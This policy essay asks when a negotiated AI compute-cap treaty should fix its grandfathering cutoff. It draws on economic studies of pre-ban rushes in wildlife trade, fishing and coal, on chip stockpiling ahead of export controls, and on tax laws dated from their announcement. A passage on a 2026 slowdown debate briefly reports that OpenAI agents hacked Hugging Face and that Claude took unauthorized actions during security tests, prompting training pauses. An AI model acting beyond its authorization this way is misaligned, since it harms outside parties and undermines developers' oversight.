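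Kaplow's conclusion depends on the reform being good. If a compute cap were a mistake, exemptions would limit the damage. He has said that readers sometimes took his 1986 article to argue for more than he intended, and he partly blamed his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) defends some exemptions. He imagines a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago, before a cheaper and better one was available. Replacing it would cost a lot and remove only a little more pollution, so it may be best to let the factory keep it while requiring new factories to buy the better one.

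Shavell's argument applies poorly to above-cap models. The old scrubber already removes most of the pollution, whereas an above-cap model does nothing to achieve the aim of the cap. The factory also chose its scrubber before anyone knew that circumstances would change, but a developer that trains after the announcement already knows they will. His reasoning could support exempting models trained before the announcement, but it gives little support for exempting later ones. He also criticizes exemptions that never end. The US Clean Air Act exempted power plants built before 1970 from its stricter standards. Many of these plants were still running when he wrote, and they caused most of the air pollution from power generation.

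### States that expect to negotiate later

Governments face a version of the same incentive. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models what regions do when they know that binding climate talks will come later. Each region first chooses how strict its own policy is, then bargains with the others over emissions. A lax early policy, such as building coal plants, makes it more expensive to cut emissions later.

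A lax region would pollute more if the talks failed. That makes failure worse for the other side, so the region can demand more in return for a deal. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect and measure it as

*α* × *c* × *e*

where *α* is the region's share of bargaining power, *c* is the damage the other region suffers from each unit of emissions, and *e* is how much the region's emissions without a deal rise as its earlier policy becomes laxer. A region with little bargaining power has a different reason to be lax. It expects to end up not much better off than if the talks had failed, so it prepares for a world without a deal, in which investments in clean technology are worth less to it.

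Even after the regions reach an agreement, both effects make emissions higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. In some cases emissions end up higher than if the regions had never negotiated. This is not a general result, and in one simple version of the model the two effects cancel out.

The brinkmanship effect carries over to AI fairly well. Chips, data centres and experienced staff make the next large training run cheaper, so a state that builds them up before talks poses a greater threat if the talks fail. Judging by the term *c*, this works best against the governments most afraid of advanced AI. Another effect carries over less well. When each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, one region's high emissions lead others to cut theirs, but a government that sees a rival training larger models may well train larger ones itself.

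Early training could also matter considerably to states. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times the computation is worth about eight months of progress at the frontier. (This is less than the 15-month lead because the frontier also advances by using more computation, which a cap would stop.) Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If only China had an exempt model at ten times the cap, it could roughly close that gap, and if only the United States had one, the gap could double. Under an entry-into-force cutoff, a state whose ratification is required can also delay ratifying until its developers have finished training.

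Beccherle and Tirole apply their model to permits that let companies pollute in the future. In the model, a region has a reason to sell such permits early if talks are coming later, because the permits commit it to higher emissions and put rights into private hands before the bargaining starts. It has no such reason if no talks are expected or if agreement is immediate. A grandfathered AI model resembles such a permit, since its owner holds something valuable that negotiators must work around. Beccherle and Tirole advise countries that can't agree on an ambitious climate treaty to at least agree to limit these early sales. When talks on AI open, governments could similarly agree on the cutoff date, even if they need years to settle the level of the cap.

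## Do long public negotiations cause a rush before the rules apply?

Ecologists and economists have studied whether people rush to act before expected bans on wildlife trade, fishing and pollution. They found large rushes in some cases and none in others. The wildlife and fishing cases are most similar to grandfathering, because traders and fishers could keep whatever they had taken before the deadline. There is less direct evidence about AI. Chinese companies bought chips ahead of American export controls, but governments have never negotiated a compute cap that might lead laboratories to rush to train models before it applied.

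### Wildlife trade before a ban

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is a treaty through which more than 180 countries limit cross-border trade in threatened animals and plants. According to The Wire's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?*, countries argue for a ban on trade in a species at a meeting held every two to three years, and the ban passes if two-thirds of the members vote for it. This process is public, so traders know which species may soon be banned from trade.

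In 2007 Philippe Rivalan and colleagues argued in *Nature* that this warning can increase the trade a ban is meant to stop. A ban generally takes effect 240 to 420 days after a country proposes it, according to The Student Zone's *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007). Rivalan's group found that legal trade tends to rise during those months as traders try to beat the deadline. They added that field work would be needed to learn how much the spikes harm wild populations.

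Kleinmann's tortoise is one of the clearest cases of a rush before a ban. Traders sold about 2,800 of them in 1994, the year before the ban took effect. According to The Wire, that was half of the estimated adult population.

Stocking up before a ban can be profitable because the ban may raise the price of what is left. The price of rhino horn rose by 400 percent on the South Korean market in the two years after CITES banned the trade, according to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, an Associated Press story about Rivalan's work. The Wire reports a tenfold rise over two years after a 1977 ban. Either increase would reward someone who had stockpiled horn before the ban and could still find a buyer. A compute cap would raise the value of an exempt model in the same way.

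Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union disagreed that delays always cause a spike. She pointed out that countries had made many proposals about elephants since 1989 without a similar spike in illicit trade. Her example is only a partial answer to Rivalan, whose figures were for legal trade, but a larger study later confirmed her doubts about a general rule.

*International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals* (Clark, 2022, Emory University) describes a study by Hugo Mialon, Tilman Klumpp and Michael Williams of all 41 mammal species and 20 reptile species that received CITES bans between 1979 and 2018. The researchers compared changes in these species' conservation status with changes for thousands of species without bans, adjusting for income, trade and population density in the countries where each species lives. Bans were associated with a reduction of up to 17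 percent in the probability that a mammal species was endangered or worse, but with an increase of up to 42.6 percent for reptiles.

Legal trade spiked before the reptile bans but not before the mammal bans, and Mialon thinks this may explain why the two groups fared differently afterward. Many of the mammals were far larger and heavier than the reptiles, so they were harder to ship, and tortoises and turtles are easier to catch. The link between the spikes and the later decline is only plausible, because the sample had just twenty reptile species and the economists had no historical data on other conservation measures. The spikes are better established. They suggest that a year's warning matters most when people can act on it quickly and cheaply, which for an AI developer would mean already having the chips.

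Mialon recommends banning trade earlier, when a species is near threatened, because last-minute trading may be more intense once only a few animals remain and prices are high.

### Fishing around the Phoenix Islands

The best-known measurement of a rush comes from Kiribati, an island nation in the central Pacific. On 1 January 2015, it closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. People had been discussing a full closure online since at least 1 September 2013, so fishing companies had about 16 months' warning.

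McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite tracking to estimate how many hours boats spent fishing in the Phoenix Islands each day from 2012 to 2016. They compared this with fishing around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands, which are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, have mostly the same species of tuna and come under similar rules. Until August 2013, fishing followed almost the same trend in both areas. Afterwards it rose in the Phoenix Islands but not in the comparison waters, and after the closure it fell to nearly zero.

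Fishing before the closure increased by 130 percent relative to the comparison waters. It would take the first year and a half of the ban to offset this increase. McDermott and colleagues also calculated that if governments announced reserves covering 30 percent of the ocean and fishers everywhere reacted the same way, the share of the world's fisheries with overfishing would rise temporarily from 65 to 72 percent.

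Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, instead attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They say fishing rose across the waters of several countries and on the high seas, including places where no ban was imminent.

Two results partly support the original study against the El Niño explanation. Fishing did not rise in the comparison waters, as it would have if El Niño had affected all of Kiribati equally, and adjusting for sea surface temperature in each area left the result unchanged. But tuna move when the ocean warms, and temperature alone may not capture where they went. Boats following the fish towards the Phoenix Islands would produce much the same satellite data. The 130 percent figure is therefore an estimate of how much fishing rose relative to nearby waters, and the share due to the coming closure could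 be much smaller.

In a later Atlantic case, good autumn fishing produced what looked like a rush before a ban. President Obama created a marine monument off New England on 15 September 2016, and most commercial fishing there became illegal on 14 November. Tuna boats appeared inside the monument during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that tuna boats were just as active right outside the monument, where the ban would not apply.

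However, the Atlantic case is a weak test of the theory. The monument accounted for less than 1 percent of the fishing grounds of the three fisheries Lynham examined, and the two months of notice fell outside the main squid and mackerel seasons. Fishers therefore had little to gain from hurrying. A developer facing a compute cap might have much more to gain.

### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

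The strongest evidence against a general rush comes from American power plants. A planned limit on pollution may increase pollution before the limit takes effect, which economists call a "green paradox". If coal mine owners expect to sell less later, they may mine more now and cut their prices, and power plants may burn the cheaper coal.

The US Acid Rain Program was a good opportunity to test this. It became law on 15 November 1990, but its cap on sulphur dioxide did not start until 1 January 1995, and at first covered only 263 of the older, dirtier generating units. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf; working paper 2012, journal version 2014) compared the plants covered first with others in the same states, which already had to meet federal pollution standards and so had less freedom to switch to dirtier coal.

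The average price plants paid for coal on the spot market, where coal is bought for prompt delivery rather than under a long contract, was 9 percent lower in 1990 to 1992 than in the previous three years. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40 percent. However, there is no comparison group for the price drop, and much of it reflects high prices in 1988. The two three-year averages differ by 14 cents per million British thermal units, but coal was only about 5 cents cheaper in 1991 than in 1989.

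The rest of the prediction mostly failed. Plants in the first phase did not burn more coal overall than the comparison plants. They did not switch to high-sulphur coal either, even though it had become relatively cheaper. From 1991 the sulphur content of their spot purchases fell relative to the comparison plants', probably because the first-phase plants were preparing for the cap.

Di Maria and colleagues did find that plants buying more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market behaved as the theory predicts. These plants increased the amount they burned by roughly 14 to 17 percent relative to other plants in the first phase. Most plants could not do this because they had long contracts with particular mines, and many were already running near full capacity. Expanding an old power plant to exploit four years of cheap coal would have made little sense.

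In some states, plants also had to get regulators to approve their plans for complying with the new law in advance. Those plants reduced the sulphur in their coal more than others did, years before they had to. During talks on a compute cap, governments could similarly ask developers how they intended to comply. A developer would then find it awkward to start a training run it had told its regulator it would cancel.

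The law also removed one reason to rush. It gave each unit allowances to emit sulphur dioxide based on how much fuel the unit had burned in 1985 to 1987, so a plant that burned more coal in 1992 got no more allowances for it. If Congress had used fuel consumption in 1991 to 1994 instead, every extra ton would have earned a plant more of these valuable allowances, and the results might have been quite different. The study was not designed to isolate this effect. Still, the programme's cutoff was several years earlier than the law, and the feared surge in pollution did not follow.

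That is also an important difference from the wildlife and fishing cases, where a trader who bought a tortoise in time could still sell it and a boat that fished before the closure kept its catch. A power plant that burned dirty coal in 1992 got some cheap electricity, but doing so didn't help it in 1995.

The length of the warning alone does not explain who rushed. Power plants had more than four years and mostly did not rush, while reptile traders had about a year and did. A long negotiation gives people time to respond, but they also need a way to speed up and a lasting benefit from doing so. A compute cap with a late cutoff would provide that benefit, since an exempt model could earn money for years.

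### Chips and memory ahead of export controls

AI companies have already faced a series of deadlines for buying hardware. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower versions that complied, including the A800. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024.

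The fear was justified. On 17 October 2023 the US government announced rules that covered the A800 and were to take effect after 30 days. Six days later it told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately. This removed most of the time Nvidia had to rush shipments to China, and meant that the chips due in 2024 would need a licence.

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had also been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, since early that year. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024. The United States announced controls on it on 2 December.

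The next deadline was for the H20, another chip Nvidia had made to fit the rules. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of them in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell them. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 27 April show $4.6 billion of H20 sales, plus $2.5 billion that it could not ship because of the new requirement. Many buyers who had tried to get H20s before the restriction therefore ordered too late.

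It is hard to say how much of this buying the controls caused. Companies everywhere wanted more AI chips after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and demand for the H20 grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025. No one has compared Chinese chip orders with those of similar companies that faced no controls, the kind of comparison McDermott and colleagues made for tuna. But the reports show that AI companies watch for coming rules and will commit billions of dollars based on a rumour.

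Stockpiled chips are also more flexible than stockpiled tortoises, because the same chips can train one model after another, or run models for customers if the expected rule never comes. This lowers the risk of preparing early for a cap. A developer could buy chips when talks open and decide much later whether to use them for an above-cap run.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

If the prospect of a limit were enough to start a rush, 2026 should have been a good year to see one. In July, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government for tools to slow development. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of the leading American laboratories endorsed a slowdown on 12 September, within nine hours of each other.

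Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, began the exchange with an essay on why companies need to pace the development of new models. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote an hour later that Amodei was right, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in the early afternoon. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but people still had to work out the details.

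Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise projects in those countries would overtake them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know their talk of slowing down was a bid to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

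President Trump rejected a slowdown on Sunday, the day after the industry seemed to support a binding limit. On 29 September AI companies signed an accord with him at the White House, but its commitments were voluntary.

Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that training slowed, at least briefly, rather than sped up. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had taken unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. After these incidents, it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests.

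Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. Most reinforcement learning has since resumed, though some high-risk environments are still on hold until they get a manual review or better monitoring.

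These pauses are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a cap. Both companies were reacting to security failures, which would have given them reason to stop even if no one had been discussing a slowdown. The pauses also affected only some reinforcement learning, and a company could continue pretraining on other chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic has put off its largest run until January 2027. If so, that would be better evidence against a rush, but a shortage of chips could also explain the delay.

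Faster training before the rules applied would also have been weak evidence of a rush. Epoch AI has reported signs that AI capabilities are improving faster than before, but ordinary competition, more chips and AI's help with research could all cause that.

The larger problem is that developers had nothing to rush for. No government had proposed a specific cap, so a company could not know whether a model of 10^26 FLOP would be above it. Nobody had suggested a cutoff date either. In September 2026, then, a developer had no sound basis for estimating the chance of a cap or its own chance of being exempt. No rush was visible, but we would expect that even if developers would race hard to beat a real deadline.

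### How to detect a rush in training

A real cap would allow a better test, because researchers could compare training runs above and below the proposed limit, before and after the announcement. Developers don't need an exemption for the smaller models, so an increase in large runs alone would suggest that the cutoff caused the rush.

This requires data that outsiders do not have. Satellites can track a fishing boat, whereas a company can start a training run without anyone outside noticing. Dean and Larsen suggest that each AI company publish a breakdown of its computing work, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. If companies began doing this before talks opened, governments would also have a record of normal behaviour to compare with what companies did afterwards.

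The comparison could still overstate the rush, because a company that hurries a large run may take chips from its smaller ones, which would widen the gap between the two groups. McDermott and colleagues faced the same problem with boats and chose comparison waters far from the Phoenix Islands to reduce it. A similarly separate group of AI models would be harder to find, since every large developer would probably come under the treaty.

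### Whether laboratories can go any faster

However, AI laboratories may already be training as fast as their chips allow, in which case a late cutoff couldn't bring any training forward. The coal study gives this some support, since plants running near full capacity had little room to respond when coal became cheaper.

Economists would have predicted the same for the Phoenix Islands. Where anyone may fish, boats should keep arriving until there is no profit left, so a planned closure should not make additional fishing worthwhile. McDermott and colleagues offer several reasons why it might have. Profits may not yet have fallen to zero. Kiribati also limited access to its waters, so boats with permission to fish could still make some profit. And experienced crews may have known the area too well for others to compete with them easily. Each fleet's share of the extra fishing was mostly in proportion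 to how much it had fished there before, which fits the last explanation.

If AI developers behaved similarly, the companies that already train the largest models would do most of the rushing, because they have the chips, staff and data. Newcomers could not catch up before the deadline.

The main reply to the objection is that a laboratory uses its chips for many things besides training. Dean and Larsen give an invented but detailed example of how a company might divide its computing power:

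| Use | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

If this company moved the 19 percent of its chips that serve customers to capabilities work, that work would have about 30 percent more chips, but the company would lose most of its customers. Moving a third of those chips is more realistic and would add about 10 percent. On these figures, switching chips away from customers would speed a company up only modestly.

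The 64 percent matters more. It covers training the next large model, as well as experiments, data preparation and running models internally. Suppose the company has 100,000 H100 chips and normally uses 10,000 of them for its largest run. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP would take about 16 weeks. If the company moved another 10,000 chips from experiments to the run, it would take about eight weeks, and service to customers would be unaffected. If it moved 40,000 instead, the run would take a little over three weeks.

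A company that is already using every chip it owns can still finish a particular model much sooner by moving chips from research to training that model. It would normally hesitate to slow its research, because today's experiments make next year's models better. But if the treaty is going to ban above-cap training, next year's models will have to be small, and some experiments that only help very large runs lose their purpose. A treaty that also restricts research complicates the choice, because it gives the company a reason to finish its experiments early too, and they would need the same chips as the training run.

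There are practical limits to rushing a training run. Chips that serve customers may be too old, or spread over too many sites, for one big run. Doubling the number of chips does not halve the time people need to fix bugs or prepare data. A model trained in three weeks with half-finished methods may also be worse than one trained carefully in sixteen. But Anthropic's response to its security incidents shows that a large laboratory can reassign many people when it has a strong enough reason, although in that case the reason was safety.

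The objection is weaker for long negotiations. A company can use only the chips it has over a few weeks, but over several years it can order more and build data centres for them. The owners of the old coal plants had no good reason to make a similar investment for a four-year advantage. However, if chip makers are already selling everything they can produce, an approaching cutoff cannot make the industry as a whole expand faster. Developers would bid up chip prices, and those that expected to gain most from an exemption would get a larger share of the chips. The total amount of training might hardly change, even as more of it went into models above the cap.

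## How do tax laws take effect from the day they are announced?

Governments planning a new tax face much the same problem as the drafters of a compute cap. If a finance minister says in March that a tax on some kind of deal will start in December, people will rush to close those deals before then. Many countries prevent this with an announcement-date rule, under which a tax, once passed, applies from the day it was announced. If parliament passes the tax in December, it covers deals made since March. Nobody owes the tax unless and until the bill passes.

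### The Interest Equalization Tax

In the early 1960s foreign companies and governments were borrowing heavily in the United States, where long-term interest rates were lower than in most industrial countries. On 18 July 1963 President Kennedy, in his *Special Message to the Congress on Balance of Payments* (1963), asked Congress to tax Americans who bought foreign shares or bonds from foreigners. The tax would be 15 percent of the value of shares and between 2.75 and 15 percent for bonds, depending on how long they had left to run. For a foreign borrower, this was equivalent to paying about one percentage point more in annual interest.

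Kennedy asked Congress to apply the tax from the date of his message, because the tax could work only if it took effect immediately. His proposal exempted purchases that buyers had already committed to. Congress took more than 13 months to pass the bill, which became law on 2 September 1964 and covered purchases from 19 July 1963, the day after the message.

If the tax had started on the day it became law, Americans would have had over a year to buy foreign securities without paying it. Laramore (1970) pointed out in *First National Bank in Dallas v. The United States*, a judgment on the tax, that this would have made the outflow of money worse.

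The government and the stock exchanges acted as if the tax already existed. On the day of the message, the Treasury published a 25-page explanation and a shorter guide with the exemption certificates attached, and sent both to members of the New York Stock Exchange. It gave the exchanges until 19 August to adapt. From then on, a foreign security could trade normally on an American exchange only if the seller was American, which made the purchase exempt. On 22 August, the Toronto Stock Exchange opened a second market in all 1,100 of its stocks, only for trades between Americans.

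American purchases of new foreign securities fell sharply, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964):

| Quarter | New foreign securities bought by Americans |
|---|---|
| January to March 1963 | $481 million |
| April to June 1963 | $518 million |
| July to September 1963 | $183 million |
| October to December 1963 | $87 million |
| January to March 1964 | $132 million |

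In the first half of 1963, Americans also bought $127 million more of existing foreign securities than they sold, but in the second half they sold $121 million more than they bought. The Senate Finance Committee thought the country's payments had improved mainly because most buyers expected Congress to pass the tax with its early effective date. The committee was arguing for the bill and had no comparison group, so its explanation needs some caution. The committee also expected the president to exempt new issues from Canada, the largest borrower, so some Canadian deals may only have been delayed until the exemption. But there was clearly no rush to buy before the law passed.

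George and Lucile Pattullo, a wealthy New York couple, bought about $563,000 of Canadian shares between November 1963 and February 1964, although their brokers had warned them about the bill. They later sued to recover the tax and lost. Laramore described their purchases as a gamble that Congress would reject the bill or add an exemption that covered them. A developer that trains an above-cap model after an announcement would be making the same gamble.

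An announcement deters people more when they think the law is likely to pass. A buyer who was 90 percent sure of the tax would have faced an expected cost of 13.5 percent on shares. At 30 percent, the expected cost would have been only 4.5 percent, and a promising share might still have been worth buying.

### How much an announcement has to say

Kennedy's message gave the rates, the main exemptions and the starting date. Ministers are often much vaguer, so some countries have rules about how detailed an announcement must be for a later law to apply from its date.

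The US Treasury writes regulations, which are detailed rules for applying tax laws. Under section 7805 of the Internal Revenue Code, a regulation generally cannot apply to a tax period that ended before the Treasury first made it public. The Treasury can make it public by filing a final, proposed or temporary version or, under section 7805(b)(1)(C), by issuing a notice "substantially describing the expected contents".

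A notice issued on 1 December can support a regulation that covers the whole calendar year, because the cutoff depends on when the tax period ended. The Treasury can apply a regulation further back to prevent abuse, or if it issues the regulation within 18 months of the law it relates to. For laws passed before 30 July 1996, regulations are retroactive unless the Treasury decides otherwise.

The code doesn't specify how closely a notice must match the final rule. For a compute cap, a statement that governments intend to limit dangerous AI would surely be too vague. A notice that gave the cap in FLOP, explained how to count post-training and named the cutoff date would give developers the information they needed.

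A cap is harder to handle if negotiators lower it after the announcement, say from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Drafters could set the cutoff at the announcement date for models above 10^26 FLOP, and at the date governments published the lower cap for models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Developers would then lose only models they knew were over the limit when they trained them.

Tax laws that apply from the day they are announced can also change before they pass. The UK's Finance Act 2010 changed the tax on sales of leasing companies from 9 December 2009, the day the government published its draft. But the government rewrote the draft before Parliament passed it, partly to make sure it collected the full tax, as Tax Journal complained. Anyone who relied on the December draft was therefore following a different rule from the one that eventually applied to them.

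Sweden is stricter about the form of an announcement. Its constitution generally forbids retroactive taxes, but *Retroactivity of Tax Legislation* (Gribnau and Pauwels, 2010), a survey of mostly European countries, describes two exceptions. A tax can apply from the day a bill reaches parliament, or from the day the government tells parliament in writing that a bill is coming. A written message to parliament has an indisputable date, unlike a series of interviews and leaks.

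### The Rees rules

In Britain, politicians worked out the conditions for backdating tax laws in arguments over tax avoidance. In July 1978 the House of Commons debated a scheme in which people joined partnerships that traded commodity futures, took an early loss to set against their other income, and left before the matching profit arrived. The Labour government had first warned on 25 November 1977 that it would act, but it wanted the new law to apply from 6 April 1976, more than 18 months before the warning.

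Sir Geoffrey Howe, speaking for the Conservative opposition, agreed that the scheme deserved no sympathy. He was willing to backdate the law to the warning but no further. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates, he relied on four conditions set out by his colleague Peter Rees:

- The government must give taxpayers a precise warning that it intends to legislate.
- It must immediately refer the problem to a committee of tax officials and professionals.
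- If the committee can find a suitable provision, the government must publish draft clauses at once, as a second warning.
- It must include the clause in the next Finance Bill, the yearly bill that changes British tax law, "without fail".

These conditions weren't law, and governments had broken them before. On 26 March 1974, a Labour chancellor outlined a tax on gifts, but Parliament was dissolved that September before passing it. After winning the general election, Labour introduced the bill in December, and the tax still applied to gifts made since March. Howe called the March version a back-of-the-envelope proposal, but noted that the House had given the bill its second reading without dissent.

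The British government later adopted a similar policy for changes announced outside the yearly Budget. Under the policy, set out in Taxation's *Protocol tackles unexpected tax changes* (2012), ministers will normally use an immediate start date only when new information shows a significant risk to tax revenue and acting at once should prevent significant losses. They must give enough technical detail for a clear warning, publish draft clauses as soon as they can, and put the change in the next available Finance Bill. They ask for comments on the draft only after the announcement, though they may consult people in confidence beforehand if this doesn't risk "forestalling", the British term for front-running.

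The policy also says that dating a change from before its announcement will be "wholly exceptional". The government soon made an exception when, on 27 February 2012, it announced a rule against companies avoiding tax when they bought back their own debt, and dated it from 1 December 2011. *Retrospective legislation* (Craggs, 2012) distinguishes this from a law that people can at least read about on the day it starts. That March, the chancellor added a much broader warning. He said he would act retrospectively against any inappropriate way around new property taxes, and that "people have been warned", but people cannot tell from a warning like that which plans are safe.

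The AI equivalent of the debt rule would be a cutoff earlier than any public plan for a cap. It would apply to developers that had no chance to act ahead of the cap, so it would do nothing to prevent a rush. Governments might still want it if existing models were too dangerous to keep, but that would be a reason to ban the models rather than to choose an earlier cutoff.

### Warnings that expire

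An early date leaves people in doubt until the bill is passed or dropped. The same 1978 bill had a clause on another avoidance scheme. The government had first announced this measure on 2 December 1976 and repeated the announcement in 1977, but left the clause out of that year's Finance Bill. Howe thought this inaction had cancelled the earlier announcements, and that the law should go back only to April 1978.

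If the Australian government announces a tax change by press release but does not introduce the bill or publish a draft within six calendar months, the Senate will amend the bill so that it starts no earlier than its introduction or the publication of the draft (Parliament of Australia, *Retrospective Application of Taxation Laws*, 1999). Senator Hill proposed a time limit on such backdating in November 1988, during a debate on a package of tax bills, and the Senate agreed with the support of the Australian Democrats, a smaller party (Parliament of Australia, *For the sitting period 1 to 10 November 1988*, 1988).

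For example, if the government announces a tax on 1 March and publishes the draft on 1 October, the tax starts on 1 October and doesn't apply to a deal made in June. The deadline is a strong default, but the Senate can make an exception by passing another resolution. The deadline gives ministers a good reason to write the bill quickly, because delay costs the government revenue.

The hypothetical treaty could just meet this deadline. Governments publish their plan on 1 March 2027 and open talks exactly six months later, on 1 September 2027. If they published a complete draft treaty when talks opened, the cutoff would stay at the announcement date. If they published no full text until they adopted the treaty on 1 June 2028, the cutoff would move to that date, and Models B and C would become exempt along with Model A.

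But this deadline would be easier to abuse in treaty talks. An Australian government that wants a tax controls its own drafting, whereas a state whose developers were training large models could object to every draft treaty until the six months had passed, making those developers exempt. It would therefore be safer to require only that the sponsoring governments publish a draft within the six months, whether or not other states had agreed to it.

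The US Congress has no such deadline. Leblang, Kliegman and Elliott (2017), in *Handicapping Potential Effective Dates for Tax Reform Based on Historical Precedent*, reviewed major tax laws since 1980. Most tax changes applied prospectively, but Congress sometimes backdated anti-abuse rules to the first public notice. The table shows three of their examples and the Interest Equalization Tax.

| Tax change | Event that set the date | Became law | Gap |
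|---|---|---|---|
| Interest Equalization Tax | President's message, 18 July 1963 | 2 September 1964 | 13½ months |
| Rule against a deal planned by Seagram and DuPont | Introduction of a bill, 3 May 1995 | 5 August 1997 | 27 months |
| Rule on partnerships that hand shares to a corporate partner | Outline of a draft, 15 July 1999 | 17 December 1999 | 5 months |
| Limits on companies moving their legal home abroad to save tax | First committee hearing, 4 March 2003 | 22 October 2004 | 19½ months |

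The invented timetable has 43 months between announcement and entry into force, 16 months more than the longest gap in the table. These American examples therefore show that an early cutoff date can remain in place through a two-year delay, but they provide little evidence about a delay of nearly four years.

Congress has also used early dates to keep people from delaying purchases. On 8 September 2010 President Obama proposed letting businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. Congress passed the tax break in December but applied it to equipment bought from the day of his speech, so that companies would not put off buying until the law passed.

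### School fees in Britain and capital gains in Canada

Private school fees in Britain were exempt from value added tax (VAT) until the end of 2024. On 29 July 2024 the Labour government published draft legislation to charge VAT at 20 percent from 1 January 2025. When a customer pays in advance, VAT normally depends on the date of payment, so parents could have avoided it by paying several years of fees before January. The government prevented this by also taxing payments made from 29 July for terms starting in January or later.

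The new government had a large majority and a precise draft, so few people could have doubted that the law would pass. But the policy was no surprise, because Labour had put it in its manifesto for the 4 July election and had backed the idea for years. Some schools already let parents pay several years' fees at once, so well-informed parents with enough savings could act months before the draft appeared. The July date stopped a rush to prepay in the autumn but came too late to stop an earlier one.

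It would have been hard to choose an earlier date, because before the election VAT on school fees was an opposition party's promise. There was no draft, and the party might not have won. The same could happen with a compute cap if a party campaigned on it or a summit spent a year discussing it. Developers would know roughly what was coming long before any government had published something precise enough to base a cutoff on.

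Canada's government, by contrast, gave ten weeks' notice of a tax increase in its budget of 16 April 2024. The increase would apply to capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares or a second home. From 25 June, companies would pay tax on two-thirds of their gains instead of half, and so would individuals on gains above C$250,000 a year. Owners could therefore sell before that date and pay tax on only half of their gains.

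Parliament never passed the increase, and the government cancelled it on 21 March 2025. Someone who had sold a holiday home in June 2024 to avoid the increase therefore saved no tax, and might otherwise have kept the home and deferred the tax for years. An announcement-date rule would have prevented this rush, because selling after the announcement would not have saved any tax. But the cancellation would then have hurt other people, such as owners who had postponed a sale because they expected to pay more.

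Taxpayers who comply with a proposed rule early can lose out if it is never finalized. In 1992 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), proposed regulations against a tax strategy used by the May Department Stores Company, and said that the final version would apply from 1989. Some taxpayers followed the proposal although it had no legal force. More than two decades later, the IRS withdrew it and issued rules that were not retroactive. *Carrying Out Agency Threats*, by Grewal, reports one commentator's complaint that people who followed the proposal had paid more tax than people who ignored it. Grewal attributes the problem to the unusual power to issue retroactive regulations, which leaves taxpayers in constant doubt.

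With a compute cap, developers could lose much more by obeying a plan that fails. A developer that cancels an above-cap run after the announcement may lose customers to a rival that carries on. If the treaty then collapses, the rival keeps its model, and fewer developers will take the next announced cutoff seriously.

### What a negotiated treaty lacks

These tax rules worked best when a single government made the announcement, was likely to pass its bill, had a precise text and took people at least partly by surprise. The Interest Equalization Tax came close to meeting all four conditions. Kennedy's party controlled both houses of Congress, and the final law kept his main provisions without significant change. Prices fell on foreign exchanges after his message, especially where Japanese and Canadian securities traded, which suggests some surprise.

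An AI treaty would have no single government to announce a cutoff for everyone. If the United States and China announced one, a developer in France could reasonably say that its own government had never warned it. Other states could make the same announcement on the same day, but some would probably join the treaty only years later. Drafters would then have to either hold those states' developers to a date their governments had not announced or give them a later date, which would encourage training to move there.

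A compute treaty would also lack the kind of dependable majority that a British government usually has in the House of Commons for its Finance Bill. It might need forty ratifications, and the US Constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Even once signed, it might never enter into force, as happened with START II.

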